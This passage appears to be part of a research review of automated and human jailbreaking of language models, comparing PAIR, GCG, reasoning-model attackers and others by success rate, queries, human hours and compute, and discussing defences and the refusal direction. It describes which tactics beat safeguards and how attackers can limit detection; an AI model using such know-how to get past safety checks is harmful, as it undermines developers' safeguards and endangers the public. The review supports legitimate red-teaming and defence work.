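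PAIR still begins with human ideas. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for the attacker model, one each for role-play, logical appeal and authority. Each set includes examples and explanations of why they might work.

They ran 30 of these conversations, or streams, in parallel and allowed each up to three attempts. They found that many short streams worked well, though the same 90 prompts could have gone into three streams of 30 attempts. Successes came most often on the first or second attempt, and further attempts added less and less. Results became worse in streams of more than 50 attempts because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

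A fresh start gives the attacker model a chance to find a different idea, while a revision usually keeps the old one. Even weak ideas add up over many starts. If each stream had an independent 8% chance of success, 30 streams would break a request 92% of the time. (Real streams are not fully independent, since a request that defeats one is more likely to defeat the others.)

This preference for breadth may reflect the attacker models of the time, since a model that learns more from each failure benefits more from continuing a conversation than from starting a new one. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using an internal OpenAI model that had not been trained to refuse. For the same number of calls to the target, successive attempts with feedback succeeded more often than independent ones, and the advantage grew with the number of calls. The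 task was to make a GPT-5-series model break its developer's instructions, which is prompt injection rather than jailbreaking, so the comparison with PAIR is not exact.

### PAIR's results in 2023 and 2024

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on 100 harmful requests, using Mistral's open model Mixtral as the attacker. The target models date from 2023 and early 2024, and all have long been superseded. GCG needs access to a model's weights, so its results cover only the two open models. The last column gives the average for ten popular templates.

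| Target model | PAIR | GCG | Human-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | – | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | – | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | – | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | – | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | 0% |

By this time GPT-4 largely resisted the famous templates, but PAIR still succeeded on nearly half of the requests. Many of PAIR's prompts used the same basic strategy as the templates, which suggests that GPT-4 had learned to refuse particular wordings more than the idea behind them. Llama 2 and the Claude models resisted both PAIR and the templates.

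The low figures for Llama 2 depend on the test as well as the model. Chu and colleagues report 48% for PAIR, 56% for GCG and 31% for the plain questions on the same model, using different requests, a different judge and different search limits. Both attacks score far higher in their test than in Chao and colleagues', so the difference probably comes mainly from the test conditions.

### Which parts of PAIR mattered

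When Chao and colleagues ran each set of instructions separately against Vicuna, role-play alone produced 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks. Authority was usually the least effective strategy. These results come from one older model, but the earlier Claude v1.3 results show that a developer can make role-play almost useless without stopping other attacks.

PAIR's success rate also depended on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, it succeeded on 88% of requests with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with the much smaller Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was the only one of the three with strong safety training, which Chao and colleagues suggest made it less likely to write attacks. They add that open models were easier to keep to the required output format.

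Later work on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) supports the idea that safety training makes a model worse at attacking. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) separates explaining why an attack failed from writing the next one. The target model was the better critic because it still had the context in which it had resisted. But when the researchers asked it to write an attack on itself, it often refused, and the attacks it did write were weaker. The best arrangement used the target as critic and a separate model as attacker. A developer that uses its own safety-trained model to test itself may therefore get a reassuring result because the model was unwilling to attack.

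Chao and colleagues also removed parts of the instructions. Without the examples, success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%, and the prompts became more direct and less creative. Without the self-assessment, success fell to 87%. The full method had an 88% success rate in their main experiment with the same pair of models, five points below the 93% here, so the six-point drop from removing the self-assessment may be partly chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 17-point drop from removing the examples.

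### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Comparing Mixtral with GPT-3.5 doesn't separate a model's ability to write attacks from its willingness to write them. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They retrained 22 open-weight models so that they would no longer refuse, then used them to attack 29 targets, making more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attacks were PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a method based on persuasion techniques. Each method had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

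The measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target's score passed that of the strongest attacker.

For each target, they described the relation with a curve. Let $a$ and $t$ be the shares of test questions that the attacker and the target answer correctly. The capability gap $\delta$ and the attack success rate (ASR) are then related by

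$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) \approx k\,\delta + b, \qquad \text{where } \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the curve levels off there and never predicts a rate outside that range. The median curve across targets has $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. For an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest in the study, it predicts a success rate of about 71% against a target that scores 38%, 31% against one that also scores 62%, and 7% against one that scores 82%.

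If PAIR used Mixtral to attack a leading model of 2026, it would probably fail, but this would tell us little about the model's resistance to a current attacker. A PAIR score also goes out of date, because new open-weight models become better attackers while the deployed model stays the same. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open-weight model.

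The exceptions to this trend were the three Llama 2 models and the smallest first-generation Llama 3 model, which were much more robust than their test scores predicted. Later Llama models followed the trend. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the cause was heavy safety training, which also led Llama 2 to refuse some harmless requests. This helps explain why Llama 2 did so well against PAIR despite being a fairly weak model. Capability predicts resistance well across many models, but a developer can make a particular model's resistance differ greatly from the prediction.

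The findings also complicate Wei and colleagues' argument that scale alone would not fix either cause of jailbreaks and could make mismatched generalisation worse. In the newer study, more capable targets were usually more robust. But they had also received newer safety training, and the attacks relied on persuasion and conversation, where a capable target may be better at working out what the user wants. The study did not test whether greater capability allows attacks through new kinds of input, as it did when GPT-4 learned to read Base64. A more capable model could therefore be harder to persuade but still more vulnerable to attacks of that kind.

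Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's success correlated most strongly with its multiple-choice test scores in social science subjects such as psychology, and less strongly with its scores in science and engineering. They suggest that persuasion and an understanding of people may matter more than technical knowledge, but the correlation doesn't prove this, and the test doesn't measure persuasion. The judge inside the attack loop made little difference to whether any of the 25 prompts worked, and a better judge only helped to pick out the best one.

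The researchers also predict that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. This prediction is more speculative because they represent a person by a fixed test score of 89.8% and assume that current automated attacks are a fair stand-in for what people do. But they acknowledge that people learn from each success and apply what they learn to new requests. People also discovered some effective strategies that automated methods had not, such as putting a request in the past tense.

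### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in a private draft before answering, can plan a whole conversation. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used four as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The nine targets were widely used models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each attacker received one of 70 harmful requests in its instructions, opened with a greeting and then had ten turns to get the answer. Unlike in PAIR, the target could see the whole conversation, so the attacker could build trust and escalate.

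GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also among the targets. The widely quoted success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests received a 5 at least once. Each request had 360 chances, with ten replies from each of 36 attacker-target pairs. The figure therefore shows how rarely a request failed in every attempt, but it is a poor guide to how likely a single conversation was to succeed.

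A target model failed on a request if any of the four attackers obtained a score of 5. DeepSeek-V3 failed on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61%, o4-mini on 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%, or two of the 70. The attackers' success rates, counting success against any target, were 90% for DeepSeek-R1, 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13% for Qwen3. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or dropped its role as attacker and tried to prevent a jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini tended to stop once they had an answer, while Grok kept asking for more detail.

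Two control experiments help show where the success came from. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests directly to the targets, even the most compliant target gave a top-scoring answer only about 4% of the time. They then used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a smaller set of requests, and only 4 of 900 replies received the top score of 5. They conclude that reasoning is essential. The comparison supports this, but it tested only one non-reasoning attacker, and Qwen3's failures show that reasoning alone was not enough.

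The attackers were also less autonomous than the title suggests. The researchers had refined the attackers' instructions through extensive testing, and included advice on handling refusals and a list of persuasive strategies. The attackers did not appear able to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target. Their tactics mostly came from the list. Flattery or rapport appeared in 85% of their messages, an educational or research purpose in 69% and a hypothetical setting in 66%. As with PAIR, people supplied the ideas once and the models then applied them to every request. The study didn't check whether all the harmful answers were accurate.

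A simple defence worked well in a small test. The researchers attached a fixed reminder to each message for the target to refuse if any earlier message had asked for or built towards something harmful. DeepSeek-R1 then obtained only five top-scoring replies from 900 attempts. We would expect this if escalation works because the target stops checking for harm across the conversation. The researchers did not measure how often the reminder would make a model refuse legitimate users.

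By mid-2026 OpenAI was training models to attack instead of only instructing them to. Wallace and colleagues made GPT-Red by rewarding GPT-5.5 for breaking a varied group of models that were learning to resist at the same time. This used about as much computing as the equivalent training stage for one of OpenAI's recent main models. In a test of prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, GPT-5.5 roughly matched human testers with a single attempt and did better when it could try attacks on the target first. GPT-Red substantially outperformed both GPT-5.5 and the human testers. Its training also included conversations that steered a model towards harmful answers, which this test doesn't measure. Because GPT-Red became a much better attacker than the model it started from, a general test of knowledge can no longer stand in for attacking skill,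 a weakness that Panfilov and colleagues had foreseen in their own curve. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of its attempts against the new model in the same kind of test.

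## What an attack costs in human time, queries and compute

Chao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that prompt-level jailbreaks took too much human labour and token-level jailbreaks too many queries. An attacker can't freely swap labour, queries and computing for one another. Skilled people are scarce, a company can suspend an account that sends too many suspicious prompts, and computing on the attacker's own hardware costs money but attracts no attention.

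### Writing a jailbreak by hand

Beginners could write working jailbreaks for the chatbots of 2023. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people who had used ChatGPT before to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The researchers counted the half who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10 as novices, and the other half as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples. Participants could try as many times as they liked and stop at any time, and each received a $15 gift card.

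The researchers scored the replies by hand, from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer. Experts reached the top scores more often and were more likely to succeed several times. Some novices never got past a refusal. Asking for the story directly always failed, and 39 of the 46 novices tried it, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. But the novices' prompts were also more varied, perhaps because the experts were copying famous jailbreaks. Some novices claimed that the fake story would protect somebody from harm, and everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer.

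Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to people's best scores, but a study this size could easily miss a modest benefit. Yu and colleagues think the help mattered little because people could succeed without it.

The study measured success rather than hours, and it tested only one request, which was milder than a request for help with a weapon. It shows that prompt-level attacks needed little expertise against a weak target, but not how much labour they need against a strong one.

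Yu and colleagues then tried to automate the work, using one language model to rewrite 766 of the participants' failed prompts and another to score the target's replies. Within 100 rounds per prompt, 729 of the 766 succeeded. The other 37 were mostly bare requests of one or two sentences. The system still depended on earlier human work, because the researchers had chosen its three kinds of rewriting after studying hundreds of jailbreaks shared online.

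### Hours of expert work against stronger safeguards

Most figures for human hours published since 2025 concern universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests to one model. Finding a universal jailbreak takes more effort than getting a single harmful answer, and it is more useful to someone planning a complicated crime.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence in which separate models screen prompts and replies. In its first large trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by this defence, or about 16 hours each on average. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. However, this prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

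In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week and challenged people to jailbreak it into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Four participants passed all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour of participants' time.

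These people sent the defended system more prompts than there are forward passes in a standard GCG run. Prompt-level attacks therefore need few queries only when the target is fairly weak.

The 3,700 hours are a poor estimate of how long one attacker would need. Many participants probably tried the same ideas, so a single skilled person might need far less time. But the demo was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed the weaknesses their users found.

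The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long its experts took to jailbreak two systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. On the earlier system, a tester needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse. On the later one, the work took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. It had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

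This improvement did not extend to all models or all subjects. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (testers who act as attackers), gave attack times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content in his December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. He also said open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers have concentrated their defences on biological weapons, and anyone with a model's weights can switch off the monitoring around it.

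The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work a developer puts into defences. It found almost no relation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attacks from a public competition ($R^2 = 0.097$), but *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* found that more capable targets were harder for attacker models to break. The two studies used different attacks, and human attackers may depend less than attacker models do on the target being easy to persuade.

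The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a British institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team attacked another model, which the newspaper does not name, with software that sent thousands of prompts. An hour of a tester's time may therefore include far more attempts than a person could type.

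### What a jailbreak is worth

Prizes give another estimate of the value of human labour. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a second programme, in 2025, that offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan put up $300,000 in prizes in October 2026 for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. These sums show what organisers will pay for a successful attack, but they don't include the unpaid time of participants who fail.

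In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The group's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), puts the difference between models at a hundredfold, so a single figure for the cost of jailbreaking a leading model would mean little.

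### The labour inside an automatic attack

Automation moves human labour from individual requests to the preparation of the attack. If $F$ is the time people spend preparing an attack and $h$ is the time they spend on each request, the total for $n$ requests is

$$\text{human time} = F + n\,h$$

Writing a new prompt for every request requires a lot of human labour per request ($h$). For PAIR and GCG, $h$ is close to zero and almost all the labour is upfront ($F$). The same is true of a universal jailbreak written by a person. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and then uses it for 100 requests, the labour averages about four minutes per request.

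For GCG, $F$ is mainly the work of designing the optimiser, which researchers have begun to delegate to AI agents, as in *Claudini*. Once the optimiser exists, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without understanding how it works.

For PAIR, much of $F$ went into writing the attacker model's instructions, which include three strategies and worked examples. Chao and colleagues write that strongly trained targets such as Llama 2 and Claude may need more manual work, including new instructions or different settings. PAIR may therefore need more labour for each new target that resists it, but not for each new request.

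Checking the answers takes labour in both kinds of attack. Chao and colleagues needed 300 expert labels just to choose PAIR's judge. Yu and colleagues trained their annotators and checked them against each other, and they say this limits how far their method can scale.

An automatic judge reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it. In Anthropic's public demo, the grader was a version of Claude that compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% of those for one question. Anthropic later found that an improved grader would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes. Anthropic's staff still had to regrade the answers of two participants who had stopped one question short and decide which of the four winning jailbreaks were universal.

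### Ten queries against 256,000

PAIR's best-known advantage is its small number of queries. On Vicuna-13B, Chao and colleagues report an average of 10 queries per successful jailbreak, compared with 256,000 for GCG. They also measured the time and memory each attack needed:

| | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per success | 10 | 256,000 |
| Running time | 34 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Memory | 366 MB on an ordinary processor | 72 GB on a graphics processor (GPU) |
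| Cost of paid model access | $0.026 | not given |

GCG uses 25,600 times as many queries as PAIR but takes only about 190 times as long. A GCG query takes less time on average because it is a forward pass on a short input and the GPU can run many at once, whereas a PAIR query requires the target to run once for every token of its answer.

PAIR's query count also excludes calls to the attacker model and the judge, so ten queries to the target involve about thirty model calls in total. The memory figure excludes the other companies' servers that did the heavy computing, which is why PAIR could run on an ordinary processor. The 2.6 cents paid for the computing on those servers.

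In 2023, anyone with a laptop and a few dollars could run PAIR on 100 requests, while GCG needed a specialised GPU running continuously for about a week.

The average of ten queries covers only the requests on which PAIR succeeded. On each request where it failed, PAIR used all 90 queries it was allowed. The last column below shows the total number of queries, including those from failed requests, divided by the number of successes.

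| Target model | PAIR's success rate | Queries per success, as reported | Queries per success, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |

PAIR needed about 24 times as many queries per success on Claude Instant as on GPT-4, because it failed on 97 of the 100 Claude Instant requests. The reported averages suggest that Claude Instant takes fewer queries to break, but they leave out the queries spent on failed requests. Including them makes less difference to the comparison with GCG on Vicuna. GCG succeeded there on 56% of requests, so its count rises to about 457,000 queries per success, still around 20,000 times as many as PAIR.

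### Ranking attacks by target calls

The number of calls to the target matters most to someone attacking a commercial service, because each call gives the company another chance to notice. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons for comparing attacks by this number. Every black-box attack has to call the target, and anyone can count the calls, whereas only the provider knows how much compute a closed model uses.

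Their protocol gives every attack the same maximum number of target calls, $B$, for each request. Every reply the target generates counts as one call, including refusals and any replies an attack uses to warm up. If $s_i(B)$ is 1 when the attack succeeds on request $i$ within $B$ calls and 0 otherwise, the success rate over $n$ requests is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(B)$$

The study tested 11 black-box attacks on 200 harmful requests, with a limit of 100 calls per request. The five targets were two Llama 3.1 models, OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models and GPT-4o. The table gives averages across these targets. A failed request counts as 100 calls, so the averages include failures, unlike PAIR's original figures.

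| Attack | What produces the prompts | Success rate | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Attacker model | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | 8 hand-written templates | 90.7% | at most 8 |
| CipherChat | 5 standard encodings | 88.5% | at most 5 |
| Best-of-N | Random changes to the text | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | Attacker model | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | Attacker model | 65.9% | 48.8 |
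| AutoDAN-Turbo | Attacker model | 61.7% | 51.2 |
| PAIR | Attacker model | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | Attacker model | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | Attacker model | 27.7% | 80.4 |
| DeepInception | 8 hand-written templates | 24.1% | at most 8 |

Simple methods did surprisingly well. Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a request and tries again, beat every attack that used an attacker model except ReNeLLM. It is also the closest attack in the table to a token-level one, because it changes the tokens but not the meaning. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, used no attacker model and made at most eight calls. But the table leaves out the time people spent writing CodeAttack's templates, the number of tokens and the price of each call, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

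The ranking of attacks depends on how many calls each is allowed, so a paper that allows only a few and a paper that allows 100 can reach opposite conclusions about which attack is stronger. On the smaller Llama model, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, but after 100 calls Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. A single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of requests with its first call, a rate that PAIR and Best-of-N had not reached after ten.

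PAIR might have done better with other settings. In their test, He and colleagues used a small attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B, and ran PAIR as one conversation of up to 100 attempts, although Chao and colleagues had done better with many short conversations.

Attacks that make fewer calls to the target model may make more calls to the attacker model. ReNeLLM checks whether each rewritten prompt still counts as harmful before sending it to the target. If it doesn't, ReNeLLM asks the attacker model to try again, up to ten times. PAIR and Rainbow Teaming used far fewer attacker calls but more target calls. No attack with an attacker model needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every level of success. Someone who wants to avoid detection would probably choose to make more attacker calls, because they can run the attacker model privately.

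The attacks that need few queries no longer worked on most requests with newer models. With a limit of 20 calls, a stricter judge and a different set of 100 requests, CodeAttack succeeded on 33% of requests with GPT-5 and on 11% with both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Best-of-N succeeded on 7%, 2% and 12%, respectively. He et al. also built an automated attack that succeeded on 85%, 80% and 46% of requests with the same three models, using an average of 7 to 14 target calls per request.

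GCG is missing from the ranking because it needs the model's gradients. An attacker could build a suffix on a private copy of a model and then try it on a commercial service with one target call, however long the search had taken. GCG's query count would therefore look very low or impossibly high, depending on whether it included only target calls or every forward pass.

### Counting the arithmetic

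*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) compares attacks by estimating the FLOPs that each step uses. It argues that FLOPs don't depend on the hardware or how well it is set up, and that a tester can convert them into energy, hours or money. He et al. object that the resources an attack uses aren't interchangeable, since two attacks with the same total may expose the attacker to very different risks of detection. Both points are right, so a tester can use FLOPs to measure how much computing an attack needs and count calls to the target to gauge how visible it is.

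The estimates rest on a standard approximation. A model with $N$ parameters, or weights, does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Processing or generating $L$ tokens therefore costs

$$C \approx 2NL$$

A backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass. Let $N_T$, $N_A$ and $N_J$ be the sizes of the target, attacker and judge. Let $L_R$ be the length of the target's reply, $L_A$ the length of the text the attacker model handles, $L_J$ the length of the judge's input and $L_O$ the length of the request plus suffix in GCG. One step of each attack then costs

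$$c_{\text{template}} = 2N_T L_R + 2N_J L_J$$

$$c_{\text{PAIR}} = 2N_T L_R + 2N_J L_J + 2N_A L_A$$

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128 + 3)\cdot 2N_T L_O + 2N_T L_R + 2N_J L_J$$

The template attack randomly picks one of eight prewritten prompt templates based on those of Wei and colleagues. PAIR adds a call to the attacker model. In this study, GCG tests 128 candidate suffixes per step instead of the usual 512. The extra 3 covers the backward pass and choosing the candidates.

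Ehghaghi and colleagues ran these attacks on 200 harmful requests and recorded how much compute each needed, on average per request, before it had succeeded on half of them. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024, in TFLOPs:

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |

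GCG used only a little more compute than PAIR on the smallest model but ten times as much on the largest. This is mainly because GCG does almost all its computing on the target, so the compute it needs grows with the target's size. PAIR and the templates use a large share of their compute on the attacker model or the judge, which stayed the same size throughout.

GCG needed 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, mostly because the largest has about 15 times as many parameters. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude from this increase that larger models are more resistant to GCG, but the success rates after ten steps are better evidence. They fell from 99% to 73% for GCG but barely changed for PAIR and the templates, which still succeeded 97% and 94% of the time on the 7B model.

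The absolute compute totals look too low for the text lengths given in the paper. The judge has 8 billion parameters and its input averages about 2,000 tokens, so by the formula a single judgement takes 32 TFLOPs. But the template attack's total on the smallest model is only 8 TFLOPs, which would fit an input of around 500 tokens much better. Using 2,000 tokens would raise every total and shrink the gap between GCG and PAIR on the 7B model from tenfold to perhaps fivefold, though the attacks would probably rank in the same order.

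A more important limit is that no attack had more than ten steps. GCG normally runs for 500 steps, with four times as many candidates in each, so here it could test at most 1,280 suffixes per request, or half a percent of the usual number. The figures therefore apply to quick successes on fairly weak models and can't show what GCG would need against a target that requires a long search. Ehghaghi and colleagues also list the automatic judge's errors and the absence of leading closed models as limits.

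In these short runs, testing one model on all 200 requests took half an hour to an hour of GPU time with PAIR or the templates, and three to ten hours with GCG. At the same speed, 500 steps of GCG would take between 45 minutes and two and a half hours per request, which is in line with Chao and colleagues' 1.8 hours.

### How training changes the price

Further training can reduce the compute needed to jailbreak a model. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. After the stage that trained the model to imitate example answers, templates needed 52 TFLOPs to reach 50% success, and neither PAIR nor GCG reached it within ten steps. After the final stage, which rewarded correct answers to checkable problems, templates needed 26 TFLOPs, PAIR 72 and GCG 504. A developer that tested only the earlier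 version would have overestimated the finished model's resistance to these attacks.

Safety training can also increase the compute one kind of attack needs while reducing it for the other. PAIR needed 45 TFLOPs against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, up from 31 against the ordinary version. GCG failed to reach 50% success on the ordinary version but reached it on the safety-trained version with 189 TFLOPs.

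With templates, the compute needed to reach 50% success on the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that safety training includes many more examples of some harms than of others. An average over all requests would hide the categories that require the least compute, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

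### Diminishing returns

More compute helps an attacker less and less. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four approaches: optimising tokens, having a model refine its own prompts, sampling many prompts and keeping the best, and breeding prompts with a genetic algorithm. They found that a saturating exponential described how success grew with FLOPs. In general, such a curve has the form

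$$s(C) = s_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-C/c}\right)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the ceiling and $c$ sets how quickly the attack approaches it. After spending $c$, the attack has reached 63% of its ceiling, after $2c$ 86% and after $3c$ 95%. An attack can therefore be cheap because it rises quickly and still have a low ceiling, and a single success rate doesn't separate the two.

Prompt-based attacks tended to use compute more efficiently than token-optimising ones. To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared both kinds of update from the same starting point, and the prompt-based updates made more progress. This suggests that PAIR's advantage comes partly from making more progress per update, as well as from using less compute for each one. We might expect this, since PAIR uses a language model that can draw on what it has learned about persuasion, while GCG can only swap one token at a time.

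They also found that models gave in more easily to requests for misinformation than to other harmful requests. Yu and colleagues' novices only had to obtain a fake news story, so their results may not hold for other kinds of harmful request.

### A worked example

The formulas make it possible to convert the famous gap in queries into a gap in compute. Suppose the target and the attacker model each have 7 billion parameters and the judge has 8 billion. Suppose also that GCG's input is 100 tokens long, the target's reply 250, the attacker model's text 1,000 and the judge's input 2,000. One round of PAIR then costs:

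| Part of the round | Calculation | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Target writes a reply | 2 × 7 billion × 250 | 3.5 |
| Attacker model writes a prompt | 2 × 7 billion × 1,000 | 14 |
| Judge assesses the reply | 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 | 32 |
| Total | | 49.5 |

Ten rounds of PAIR take 495 TFLOPs. A GCG forward pass takes 2 × 7 billion × 100 FLOPs, or 1.4 TFLOPs, so 256,000 of them take about 358,000 TFLOPs. The 500 backward passes would add less than 1%. GCG uses 25,600 times as many queries as PAIR but only about 720 times as much compute, because one PAIR round takes as much compute as 35 GCG forward passes.

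The judge accounts for almost two thirds of PAIR's compute, and the target for only 7%. If the attacker replaced the judge with a list of refusal phrases, ten rounds would use 175 TFLOPs and the gap would grow to about 2,000-fold. But the list would misclassify more responses than the judge, and someone might have to spend time checking the results by hand.

A suffix can also be reused across requests. Zou and colleagues trained a universal suffix on 25 requests, which takes at most 25 times as much compute as a search for one request, or about 9 million TFLOPs here. After that, each new request needs only one reply from the target. The suffix would use less total compute than ten rounds of PAIR per request only after about 18,000 requests, so a tester with 100 requests would use less with PAIR. An attacker might save compute with the suffix, but only if it kept working on that model for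 long enough or transferred to others, as suffixes from the 0.5B model did for 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B in Ehghaghi and colleagues' test.

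## What people and filters can read in an attack

Even if a prompt works, a moderator may notice it, or a program may block it before it reaches the model. Prompt-level attacks are harder to detect because they look like ordinary text. This advantage was large in 2023, but it has shrunk as researchers have made optimised attacks more fluent and combined them with readable ones.

### Two meanings of "interpretable"

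Chao and colleagues counted interpretable prompts among PAIR's advantages. "Interpretable" can mean that a person can read a prompt and see what it asks for and which tactic it uses, or that someone can explain why the prompt made the model comply. A role-play prompt is easy to read, but a reader usually can't say why the model accepted this story and refused a similar one.

Chao and colleagues list interpretability among both PAIR's strengths and its limits. They write, without elaborating, that PAIR "may be less interpretable than optimization-based schemes" because it searches over candidate prompts. This is probably because GCG follows an explicit formula, so a researcher can check why it made each swap, whereas an attacker model generates PAIR's next prompt. The attacker model outputs a reason for each revision, but that reason is only a prediction of what will work.

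Garbled suffixes are hard to read but convenient to study, because the request stays the same and only the text after it changes. A researcher can replace the suffix with a random one of equal length and compare what happens inside the model. A role-play prompt changes the whole setting of the request, which makes a fair comparison harder to build.

### What a suffix does inside the model

A model represents each token in a prompt as a list of numbers, called the token's internal state, and updates it in a series of layers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The chat software adds marker tokens to show where the user's message ends, and these are the last tokens before the reply. The model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches them, so researchers often look in their internal states for signs that the model is about to refuse.

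Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a sign in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model they averaged the internal states $x$ over a set of harmful requests $H$ and a set of harmless ones $B$, and took the difference:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

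Arditi and colleagues call $r$ the refusal direction. When they removed it from the models' internal states, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. The direction therefore helps to cause refusals. It is less clear what the direction represents, but they suggest it could be something like "harm" or "danger".

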